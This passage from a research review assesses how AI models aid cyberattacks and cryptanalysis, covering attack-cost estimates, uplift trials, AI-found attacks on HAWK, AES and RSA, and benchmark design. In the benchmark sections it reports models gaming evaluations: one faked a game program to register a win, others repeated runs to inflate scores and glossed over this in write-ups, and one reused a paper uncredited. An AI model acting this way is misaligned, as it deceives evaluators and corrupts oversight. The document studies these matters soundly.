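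| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a vulnerability to gain access | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |

These shares limit how much an attacker can save through help with any one phase. If a model made weaponization free, an attack with the average shares would still cost 64% as much as before, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If the three most expensive phases were free, it would pay for between three and four times as many. These estimates treat money as the only constraint. A group that has nobody able to build the tools cannot attack at all, and help with one phase could make an attack possible.

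The averages are also sensitive to outliers. SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000. And a Google salary is a poor guide to what a criminal group pays its staff, although this error affects the dollar amounts more than the shares.

Rodriguez and colleagues then used 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) to test the skills that the costly phases require. In some, the model had to find and exploit a vulnerability on a single machine. In others, it had to avoid detection or reach a goal across a small simulated network. Each challenge tested at least one skill from a costly phase, but the set did not reproduce all seven archetypes from beginning to end.

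The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security, 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. Many of its failures came from simple errors in typing commands. The researchers concluded that the model would not give attackers any breakthrough ability.

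By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the same 12 hard challenges, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Comparing this with the earlier score somewhat overstates the improvement, because Gemini 3 Pro had at least ten attempts at each challenge and needed only one success. Even so, the company could no longer learn much about later models from the hard challenges.

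The costing method has lasted better than the challenges, though Rodriguez and colleagues did not complete its last step, which was to turn the results into a "cost differential score" for each model. They published solve rates and a chart of possible savings by phase, but readers cannot work out from 11 solved challenges how many dollars an attacker would save.

### What novices can do

The Google estimates assume a professional attacker. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of less skilled people. AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, and between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attack chains, which involved network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models, including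 GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

AI access made little measurable difference. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background, but the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests the models helped them get started more than they helped them carry out the attack. Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals.

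A null result from 157 people does not rule out a useful effect, especially when they are split into groups by skill and AI access. But the trial measured uplift, which the benchmarks do not.

In June 2026, less than a month after the trial's publication, RAND reported that an AI agent had solved every challenge from the trial in under an hour, and that the whole set had cost less than $20. People in the trial had up to eight hours and the help of a chatbot. The researchers used Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, wrote simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

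RAND concluded that such attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. This is plausible, but researchers rather than novices ran the agent in the second study, and they may have been better than beginners at noticing that it had stalled. The two studies also used different models in different ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from newer models and how much from letting an agent do the work instead of having a model advise a person.

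RAND's own reservation is that the challenges contain vulnerable systems that nobody is defending, and that models now solve them too easily for the results to be informative. It therefore calls for active defenders, who could detect an attack and respond to it. A test without them measures the attacker's gains from AI but not the defender's. The success rate it supplies for the break-even rule may be much too high for any organisation with a working security team. Tests with active defenders would be more expensive to build, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

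### What capability testers reply

Every risk estimation method described here needs capability data. Lukošiūtė and Swanda use test scores in their frequency estimate, and more formal methods depend on such scores even more. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a method in which security experts look at the hardest tasks a model can solve and estimate how likely an attacker using it is to complete a given step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends the idea to nine complete models of attacks. Human experts and language models simulating experts use benchmark scores to estimate the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the harm. A computer then randomly samples from the ranges they gave many times to produce an overall estimate with its uncertainty.

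Neither method can be better than the scores that go into it. Both have used Cybench, where GPT-5.5 now solves 94% of the tasks. A stronger model could score at most six points higher, even if it were much more useful to an attacker.

Data about attackers also arrive late. The phishing figures for 2023 could not have helped anyone decide whether to release ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic's analysis of 832 malicious accounts covers only people it had already caught and had enough detail about. The RAND trial ended in January and was published in May, and by then its chatbots were no longer the best tool available to a novice. A developer can run a capability test before releasing a model, while it can still add safeguards or delay the release.

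Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss a further objection, that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. A capability that attackers have no use for today could become practical after a small change in price or technology, so broad testing works as an early warning. They accept that their framework is incomplete but reply that researchers cannot study everything and need some way to set priorities. That is a good reason to spend less on measuring how well models write phishing emails, but a weaker reason to stop running cheap automated tests, because the harm from missing a sudden improvement is much greater than the cost of the test.

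Google DeepMind already combines the two approaches. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges, which was enough to trigger the company's early warning. However, the company's threshold for serious concern is based on risk. A model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. To judge whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached it, the company considered its estimates of what each phase of an attack costs and ran 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks. The model finished none, and the company's experts decided that it had not reached the threshold.

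## The case for testing work on unsolved problems

Google DeepMind's costing method only works for tasks that somebody already knows how to do. An expert can estimate how many days it takes to write a piece of malicious software, but not how many it would take to solve an open problem such as breaking AES. The case for watching reformulation is that one new method could weaken many systems at once.

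The flaw behind an exploit is usually in one program, and a patch closes it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had already found such flaws in encryption software, where programmers had implemented an algorithm incorrectly. Anthropic's newer results concern the algorithms themselves. A mathematical weakness affects even programs that use the algorithm correctly, and fixing it means lengthening the keys or replacing the algorithm, which can take years. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had planned to finish replacing older algorithms in their own systems several years from now, are hurrying to do so by mid-2027 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Replacing an algorithm also does not protect encrypted files that an eavesdropper has already copied.

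Much of the world's encryption depends on very few ideas. Public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret, needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to undo without a private key. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that people have found only a handful of such calculations, and that too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks. He is less worried about symmetric ciphers such as AES, in which both parties share one key, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle.

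Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because years of attempts to solve them have failed. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) concludes that cryptographers must keep reassessing this trust as the tools for finding attacks improve. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) expects AI agents to end "security by scarcity of human attention". Some algorithms may have survived mainly because few experts had time to study them, much as a scarcity of attackers has protected small companies. By October 2026, some leading cryptographers worried that AI's progress in mathematics would threaten encryption, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

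The size of the possible gain is another reason to treat reformulation separately. Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits, and a strength of k bits means that the best known attack takes about 2ᵏ operations. Running the same attack s times faster changes the strength as follows:

new strength = k − log₂(s)

An eightfold speed-up removes three bits of security, however long the key is. A reformulation can instead cut the bits of security in half, removing 64 from a 128-bit scheme and 128 from a 256-bit scheme. Defenders who lengthen their keys then get only half the bits of security they expected.

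Whether AI models can do this is an empirical question, and since July 2026 there have been enough published results to examine it. Four questions help distinguish a reformulation from faster work on a known method. Was the target an unsolved bottleneck? Did the model or a person change the framing? How much effort did it take to solve the problem in its new form? Who checked the answer?

### The attack on HAWK

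HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message came from the holder of a private key. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic announced on 28 July 2026 that Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to recover the private key.

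HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible, but had not settled whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. The model found one, which let it restate key recovery as a smaller problem of a well-studied kind. The new problem still becomes exponentially harder as it grows.

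Cryptographers had expected an attack on HAWK-256, a small version of the HAWK scheme, to take 2⁶⁴ operations. The new attack takes 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Anthropic describes the general effect as halving the key strength, although 38 bits is closer to three-fifths of 64. The designers published HAWK-256 as a challenge for people to attack, and the versions they proposed for real use are still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement. Nobody had deployed it, so no users were at risk.

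Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The one Anthropic researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks.

Several agents worked on the problem at once. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another kept working on the idea and found a way to make full use of it. After exchanging messages, the two agreed that the attack worked. A test that gave one agent a single attempt could easily have recorded a failure.

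The attack was easy to check because it runs end to end and anyone can see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic shared it with HAWK's designers in June, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company thanked them for helping to verify it.

### The attack on seven rounds of AES

AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten of them in the version with the shortest key. Cryptographers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version between 200 and 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time.

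The attack is still useless in practice. It takes 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under the same key. At a trillion messages per second, that would take more than a trillion years. Cryptography Engineering calls the result a modest improvement on work from 2013. It also expresses doubt that a real computer would achieve the full calculated speed-up, since nobody can run the attack to check.

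This is a weaker case than HAWK on the four questions. The target was an unsolved problem and still is. The model found a new idea that makes one of the attacker's guesses unnecessary, but it added the idea to an approach that people had been refining for years.

The human contribution was also different. A researcher built a scaffold in which the model could propose and test hypotheses. The first runs produced nothing useful because the model concluded that progress on such a well-studied cipher was impossible. The researcher urged it to look for original ideas, suggested the seven-round target, and refused when it tried to switch to another cipher. In the three days leading to the main idea, the model received only three substantive messages, none of which contained mathematics. It wrote about a billion tokens, again at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher's role was to choose the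 problem and keep the model working on it, and the model would probably have stopped otherwise.

Anthropic also described preliminary results that made a bigger practical difference to their targets. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, needed 2⁸⁶ operations, while the model's attack ran in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher has 24 rounds, so this attack doesn't affect real systems either.

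### Forging and factoring with RSA

RSA is a public-key system from 1977. Each key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor the number into those primes gets the private key. Keys of 1,024 bits are now considered legacy, and NIST has long advised against using them for new signatures.

In September 2026, researchers forged a signature under a 1,024-bit RSA key without factoring it, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). The forgery took 1,380 core-years, according to Antipov's Russian news report, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026). A core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. Factoring the key would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years, roughly 360 to 725 times as much computation.

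The forgery is also a narrower achievement, because the attacker gets a signature but not the key, and must first have the signing service process about 4 billion requests. The attack doesn't work on some signing devices because of how they handle messages. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, judged the attack not very practical yet, though within reach of a government.

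Two months later, two Google DeepMind agents repeated the forgery on the same key with the same algorithm and needed only 391 core-years. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own bugs. The computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 processor cores, compared with five months for the September experiment. Most of the improvement came from better code and better organisation of the work. The agents did this engineering, but the reformulation they relied on came from people. Their target was also slightly easier, because they attacked a software simulation of a signing device, while the September group used real hardware.

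DeepMind's other results on RSA-1024 come closer to reformulation, but nobody has run them at full size. One is a new method for forging signatures on short message fingerprints, which the researchers estimate to be about 1,600 times faster than the earlier algorithm. The other would make it cheaper to factor many keys. After a preparatory computation that costs about as much as breaking one key, each further key would cost about a thirtieth of the usual amount. In units of the cost of one key, the total for N keys is:

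total cost ≈ 1 + N/30

Attacking a hundred 1,024-bit RSA keys would cost a little over four times as much as attacking one. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that factoring a single key of that size would take about $30 million of computing, so the cost of a hundred would fall from $3 billion to $130 million, or $1.3 million each. That would matter to an intelligence agency with a long list of old keys. However, the saving so far exists only in a mathematical model, and keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes Google DeepMind's agents as working with cryptographers, so it is also unclear who deserves credit for the ideas.

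The factoring records of September 2026 involved no reformulation. A team at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 decimal digits, using software it built and ran with its coding agent, Devin. The computation took 13.5 GPU-years (years of work by one graphics chip) and cost roughly $400,000. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher who also co-wrote the HAWK paper, factored the larger RSA-896 with Claude and some idle graphics chips (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to the chips, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

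Nobody had factored either number before, but researchers already knew how to do it, and the obstacle was the amount of work. Both teams used the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size, and AI shortened the calendar time by a factor of roughly four to eight. RSA-2048 is still about 10¹¹ times too hard for this method, and would be about 10⁹ times too hard even if the software were a hundred times faster. Anyone can verify the results by multiplying the factors, but a result that is easy to verify need not involve a new idea.

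Converting the published speed-ups into bits puts the results on one scale.

| Result | Speed-up | Bits removed | Run in full? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 key recovery | 67 million times | 26 | Yes |
| Seven-round AES | 200 to 800 times | 8 to 10 | No |
| RSA-1024, forging instead of factoring (human researchers) | 360 to 725 times | 8 to 10 | Yes |
| The same forgery, rerun by DeepMind's agents | 3.5 times | 2 | Yes, on a simulated device |
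| RSA-1024 forgery with a short fingerprint | about 1,600 times | 11 | No |
| Each further RSA-1024 key after preparation | about 30 times | 5 | No |

The scale does not measure how dangerous an attack is. The AES result and the human forgery removed about the same number of bits. The forgery reduced a task at the edge of feasibility to a few months' computing, but the AES attack was so far from feasible that removing nine bits made no practical difference.

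### Whether one method has weakened many systems

The published results are strong evidence that models can reformulate problems, but much weaker evidence that one reformulation can damage many systems. The HAWK attack does not transfer to the other signature schemes NIST is considering, or to lattice cryptography in general. It does not affect Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, because Falcon depends on a different hard problem. The AES attack reaches only seven rounds, and the RSA work affects only keys that careful organisations have already stopped using.

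Newer findings may be broader. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US security agencies gave a similar assessment three days earlier. As Johnson points out, nobody has said which standards are affected, or whether the discovery breaks them or only weakens the assumptions behind them.

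Anthropic has separately published a paper on theoretical weaknesses in two algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. One is ML-KEM, which many organisations are about to adopt. The weaknesses are not serious enough to stop anyone using it, but ML-KEM will protect a large share of the world's communications, so the paper fits the argument about breadth better than HAWK does.

None of the four questions has a public answer for the undisclosed findings. The companies' decision to speed up their own migration is some evidence that they take the findings seriously, since moving early is expensive. But speeding up would also be sensible if the weakness were modest and they expected models to find worse ones soon.

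### Old ideas and human help

Green considers the HAWK result meaningful and the AES result a small step, and finds no fundamentally new mathematics in either. The attack on HAWK extends well-known tools, and Green thinks it succeeded because someone finally applied them thoroughly. Green finds this especially worrying because AI is good at applying known tools thoroughly. The models can now understand existing attacks, combine them into new ones and extend them without detailed human guidance, which Green calls impressive but not yet superintelligent.

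Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, is more sceptical about how the companies tell the story. Saarinen thinks that the HAWK team knew most of the attack's ingredients well, and that OpenAI and Anthropic make research sound as if a single instruction were enough. Saarinen's own work turning one published attack into code took perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. This is a fair warning about publicity, but Anthropic's account of HAWK does mention occasional guidance. The two jobs also differed, because Saarinen was an expert steering each step and Anthropic's researchers did not know enough cryptography to do that.

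*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* takes a position between these. It credits agents with inventing new attack techniques but finds that a language model stalls on serious cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, without a purpose-built scaffold. If so, a poor result from a model tested without one is weak evidence of what a well-equipped team could do with that model.

Human experts were also close to a result on HAWK. Cong Ling and colleagues had presented a method at a 2026 conference that halves the dimension of a related problem and might have led to a similar attack. After Anthropic's announcement, Ling wrote to NIST's public forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and that the group had been outpaced. The model may have brought the discovery forward by months rather than years. Such late discoveries also happened before AI. Researchers completely broke SIKE,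 a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, with an attack that took an hour to run on a laptop.

For someone deciding what to monitor, it doesn't matter much whether the ideas were new. HAWK's designers knew most of the ideas but had not combined them, and combining them was enough to end the scheme. The distinction does help predict which schemes are at risk. A model that mainly recombines known tools should do best against young public-key schemes that have rich mathematical structure and that few people have studied, and worst against AES.

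The dispute over human help matters more, because the amount of help needed determines who could repeat the work. The two Anthropic researchers chose the target, provided a scaffold and showed some persistence, all of which a determined attacker could do. A government could easily afford the $100,000. Access to Mythos Preview was harder to get, since the model was not publicly available.

Saarinen's own results suggest that publicly available models can also contribute when an expert directs them. In 2023–24, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran a prize competition for breaking weakened versions of McEliece, another public-key system. The hardest challenge anyone solved before the deadline had a difficulty label of 83. Saarinen's experiments with AI led to an extension of a known attack that solved five harder ones, including one labelled 252 in about six minutes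 on a laptop. The competition's own scripts confirmed the keys. However, the attack works only on particular weak settings, and the labels come from a crude estimate of brute-force effort, so they exaggerate the improvement.

### Checking as the new bottleneck

Green writes that "verifiability is now the bottleneck" because models produce results that only look real even more readily than real ones. In Anthropic's work on AES, for example, the model found the improved attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and spent several hundred hours learning enough to judge it. Software that checks proofs line by line can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the proof establishes the right statement.

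Models can also speed up checking. In June 2026, a month before Anthropic's announcement, Ling and colleagues published a different attack on HAWK. Longer keys would have offered little protection against it if it worked, but it depended on four unproved assumptions. With the help of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Saarinen implemented much of the attack in two days. At the smallest size, 17 of 2,467 trials succeeded, and at the next size none of 51 did. Working with AI, Saarinen traced the failures to one of the assumptions within days.

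Slow checking constrains defenders more than attackers. A standards body has to decide whether to trust a doubtful claim about an algorithm that millions of people use, which may take months of expert time. An attacker can ignore any claim that does not lead to a working attack, and can confirm that an attack works by recovering a key. Slow checking therefore offers little protection against the most harmful discoveries.

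Outsiders find it even harder to check results that companies keep secret. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), which tracks such claims, reports that 21 cryptographers launched a group on 29 November to advise on disclosing breaks in encryption. At the time, there were rumours that an AI company had broken RSA, but nobody had published a method or shown a broken key of realistic size.

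Published successes also don't show how often models fail. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions improvements of less than tenfold on three other algorithms but does not say how many it attacked without any result. A model that succeeds on one target in three is very different from one that succeeds on one in three hundred, even if both produce the same two papers. Estimating the success rate requires a set of problems chosen in advance. Anthropic and several universities created CryptanalysisBench, a collection of 191 tasks, for this purpose.

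## How to test whether a model can reformulate a problem

Benchmarks normally use tasks that somebody has already solved, so the designers can grade the answers and say how long an expert would need. An unsolved bottleneck has no answer key or human completion time, so its difficulty is unknown. If every model fails, the models may lack the ability or the problem may have no practical solution. Solved problems avoid this uncertainty, but most of their solutions are published and may be in the training data, so a model could pass by remembering how someone else reformulated the problem.

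Three published tests approach this dilemma differently. One mixes broken and unbroken ciphers, one gives credit only for a huge improvement on an open problem, and one uses a solution too recent to be in the models' training data.

### Broken, unbroken and weakened ciphers

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tests models on attacking 191 cryptographic schemes in six families: block ciphers, hash functions, authenticated encryption, key encapsulation (which sets up a shared secret), public-key encryption and digital signatures. Most of the schemes are entries from four NIST competitions. Nobody planted the weaknesses, and experts missed some of them for years.

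An agent gets the source code and two hours to write an attack program. The benchmark tests the attack in a game against a separate program, which holds the secrets and answers only the queries the rules allow. The attack might have to recover a key, forge a message or work out which of two messages a ciphertext contains. The benchmark then reruns the attack with fresh secrets, so a persuasive explanation is not enough to pass.

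In games where a random guess is right half the time, the attack must win at least 17 out of 20. The chance of doing so by luck is:

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.13%

The four numbers count the ways of winning exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 games. This protects against lucky guesses but not against cheating. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model set up a fake copy of the game program that reported a win, and the checker accepted the false win.

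The five models in the main experiment were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2. Each model had two attempts at every task and needed to succeed in only one.

| Part | Contents | Results in July 2026 | What a success can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 49 schemes with known practical attacks | Each model broke 32 to 42 (65% to 86%) | The model can carry out an attack, possibly from memory |
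| Tier 2 | 142 schemes with no known attack or only very slow ones, at full strength and in three weakened versions | Each model broke 6 to 12 at full strength, and 24 to 61 in at least one version | At full strength, a new finding; in a weakened version, skill at adapting known methods |
| Challenge set | Weakened versions of seven production ciphers, at the limit of published research | Far from saturated | A major advance |

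Mythos 5 scored highest on both tiers. These figures probably understate what the best models can do, because several stronger models have appeared since July and the safeguards on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the test altogether.

### What the tiers reveal about reformulation

Some Tier 1 attacks clearly require reformulation, because several of the schemes depend on a supposedly hard problem that is ordinary linear algebra once someone understands the code. But many other Tier 1 attacks exploit something simpler, such as a missing check on message length. About 22% of each model's successes used bugs in the reference code rather than flaws in the design. The total score is therefore a poor measure of reformulation.

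The records of the attempts help somewhat in distinguishing reformulation from recall. FEAL-4 is an old block cipher that textbooks use to teach code-breaking. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 recognised it immediately and named the published attack. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 mentioned no earlier work, rewrote the cipher as a system of equations and used a general-purpose solver to find the key. Sonnet 5 recalled the published attack but used a solver anyway. Rewriting a cipher as equations is technically a reformulation, but a routine one that needs little insight. On harder targets, the solvers often ran out of time. The records can also be misleading, because agents were told not to rely on remembered solutions and might have presented a remembered attack as their own derivation.

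AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, allows a cleaner test. The best attack on it appeared in May 2026, after every training cutoff that model developers had disclosed. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by keeping the same secret while changing a public setting. An attacker learns something from each setting, so an attack that needs fewer settings is better. The published attack turns the search for the secret into an equation with one unknown and works with as few as 11 settings.

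Fluri and colleagues gave six models five versions of this task, which allowed between 11 and about 256 settings. Four models won at least once with 25 settings or more, but none won with 15 or 11. No model found the published reformulation in any version. The winners used a more elementary method, although two of them improved it with a shortcut that isn't in the published paper.

The level with 15 settings is probably the fairest test of whether a model can find the missing idea, because the published attack takes about an hour there. With 11 settings it takes about 33 hours, so even a model with the right idea would have struggled to finish within the benchmark's usual two-hour limit. The results were also noisy. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 won with 150 settings but lost when allowed more, even though the same attack would have worked.

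Memory is less likely to explain successes in Tier 2. Together, the five models broke 14 schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks used bugs in the reference code, two used gaps in the specification, and only two exposed flaws in the design. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found how to recover the full key of SpoC, an authenticated encryption scheme. Mythos 5 also broke KINDI, a key encapsulation scheme, which revealed an error in its published security proof.

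Both findings seem to be new, but neither is clearly a reformulation. The SpoC attack depends on how the scheme handles one unusual kind of input, and the KINDI attack depends on a check that the designers had wrongly proved unnecessary. A careful reader could find either flaw without restating the underlying problem, so novelty alone does not establish that a finding is a reformulation.

### Partial credit and its limits

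The weakened versions let a benchmark measure progress before any full scheme is broken. But removing a single round can make a cipher much easier to break. The best attacks on five and six rounds of AES take about 2¹⁶ and 2⁴⁰ operations. The best attack on seven rounds took about 2¹⁰⁰ before Mythos Preview improved it, so removing rounds gives no problem of intermediate difficulty between six and seven.

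There is no established way to weaken most of the other schemes, so Fluri and colleagues had Opus 4.8 propose an easy, a medium and a hard version of each. Some of the changes accidentally broke the scheme in ways unrelated to its design, which gave each model eight or nine successes that are not evidence of cryptanalytic ability. The remaining attacks mostly applied textbook methods. Genuine successes became rare in the hard versions, where Mythos 5 broke about eight schemes and the other models about one each.

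These attacks are poor evidence of original thinking. They are still relevant to the threat, because the attack on HAWK also came mainly from applying known tools thoroughly.

The challenge set gives no credit for theoretical progress, so even Mythos Preview's faster attack on seven-round AES would score zero. Each agent had eight processor cores, which could perform about 2⁴⁶ operations in two hours at a billion per second per core. The best published attacks on the challenge ciphers take between about 2⁶¹ and 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

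A low score also doesn't show whether a model lacked the right idea or needed more time to carry it out. When Mythos 5 had sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, up from 42, and 75 Tier 2 schemes in at least one version, up from 61. On about 49 of the 57 tasks that changed from failure to success, it had already found the weakness in the two-hour run. It used the extra time to find a practical method, finish a search or debug code.

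### A prize for a 160,000-fold speed-up

*Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* avoids most of these ambiguities because only a very large advance counts as success. It is one of the open problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The task is to write a program that factors the product of two primes much faster than any known method for non-quantum computers.

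The submitter chooses the size of the primes. The checker then generates new numbers, runs the program for up to 30 minutes in total and confirms the factors. It estimates how long the best known method would have taken and divides that by the program's actual time. The result counts only if it exceeds a cutoff:

cutoff = 16 × 10 × 1,000 = 160,000

The factor of 16 allows for a program that runs on several processor cores, because the estimate assumes one. The factor of 10 covers errors in the estimate and differences in hardware. The remaining factor of 1,000 is the improvement Epoch AI wants to see.

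Suppose the best known method would need a billion seconds (about 32 years) for a given number. To be more than 160,000 times faster, the program would have to finish in less than 6,250 seconds. That is longer than the 30-minute limit, so the time limit is the stricter requirement. For a number that would take the known method 100 million seconds (about three years), the program would have to finish in less than 625 seconds, which is within the limit.

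A 160,000-fold speed-up removes about 17 bits of security. Of the 2026 attacks whose speed-ups are public, only the one on HAWK-256 removed more. Factoring records set with the standard method would not qualify, however large the number factored.

The high cutoff makes a false success very unlikely, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the test can also miss important discoveries. A new factoring algorithm that was 1,000 times faster on a single core would be a historic result but would score zero.

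In November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the problem as unsolved. The listing is weak evidence that nobody has a solution, because a company or government that could factor large numbers quickly would have good reasons not to submit its program.

### A method the models had never seen

Epoch AI's other test uses a problem that people solved too recently for the models to know the answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a better way to improve a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each agent had a strong existing method to start from, 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

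On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded gains outside the rules. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 reached only 2%, according to Owen's full report of the same title (2026).

Both models repeated almost identical training runs to give random variation more chances to produce a high score. The records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol did not mention the repeated runs in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. An automatic scorer would have accepted some of these gains.

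The test also went out of date before Owen and Bye published it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in the meantime, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by building on a partial copy of SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Neither model matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text of the paper, so knowing the idea was evidently not enough to reproduce the result.

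These results apply only partly to cryptography. Training experiments are slow and noisy, so an agent can try few ideas and may be unable to tell a small improvement from luck. An attack on a weakened cipher may run in seconds and either recovers the key or doesn't, so a model can reject bad ideas much faster.

The goals also differ. SDPO improved on methods that already worked, and achieving even 15% of its gain has some value. An unsolved bottleneck has no working method to improve, and an attack that gets 15% of the way to a key may be worthless. A model could be good at one kind of search and bad at the other. The test also covered only one invention, so it can't show how often the models would succeed on other inventions.

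In machine learning research, whether models produce new ideas seems to depend on the task. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Fable 5 contributed new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even newer models tended to reuse existing ideas in research tasks. The models' difficulty with putting known ideas into practice is probably the finding that best carries over to offensive cyber work, since it also limited them in CryptanalysisBench.

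### Choosing between the designs

| | CryptanalysisBench | Factoring problem | Unseen training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of novelty | Doubtful in Tier 1, good for design flaws found in Tier 2 | Very strong if anyone succeeds | Good until models train on the paper |
| Automatic checking | Of whether an attack works, but not of what kind of attack it is | Complete | Of the scores, but not of how the agent got them |
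| Partial credit | Through weakened versions | None | A percentage of the known gain |
| Danger of publishing a real weakness | Low for rejected schemes, higher for production ciphers | High if the method works on RSA keys | Low, because the result is not an attack |

It is hard to design a test that gives partial credit and also provides evidence of novelty. A small speed-up could come from tidier code or better hardware, so if the test rewards small gains, people have to examine how the model achieved them. A 160,000-fold speed-up is too large for those explanations to be plausible, so a computer can do all the marking.

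Publishing an attack is more dangerous when the target is more important. Most of the schemes in CryptanalysisBench lost their competitions, so an attack on one of them threatens few people, if any. A fast method for factoring products of two primes of similar size would threaten RSA, which relies on such numbers. Epoch AI also accepts methods that work only when one prime is much smaller than the other, which would not directly endanger ordinary RSA keys. Testing models on weakened versions of important ciphers is a reasonable compromise, although someone may be able to extend an attack on a weakened version to the real one.

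### Who supplied the new framing

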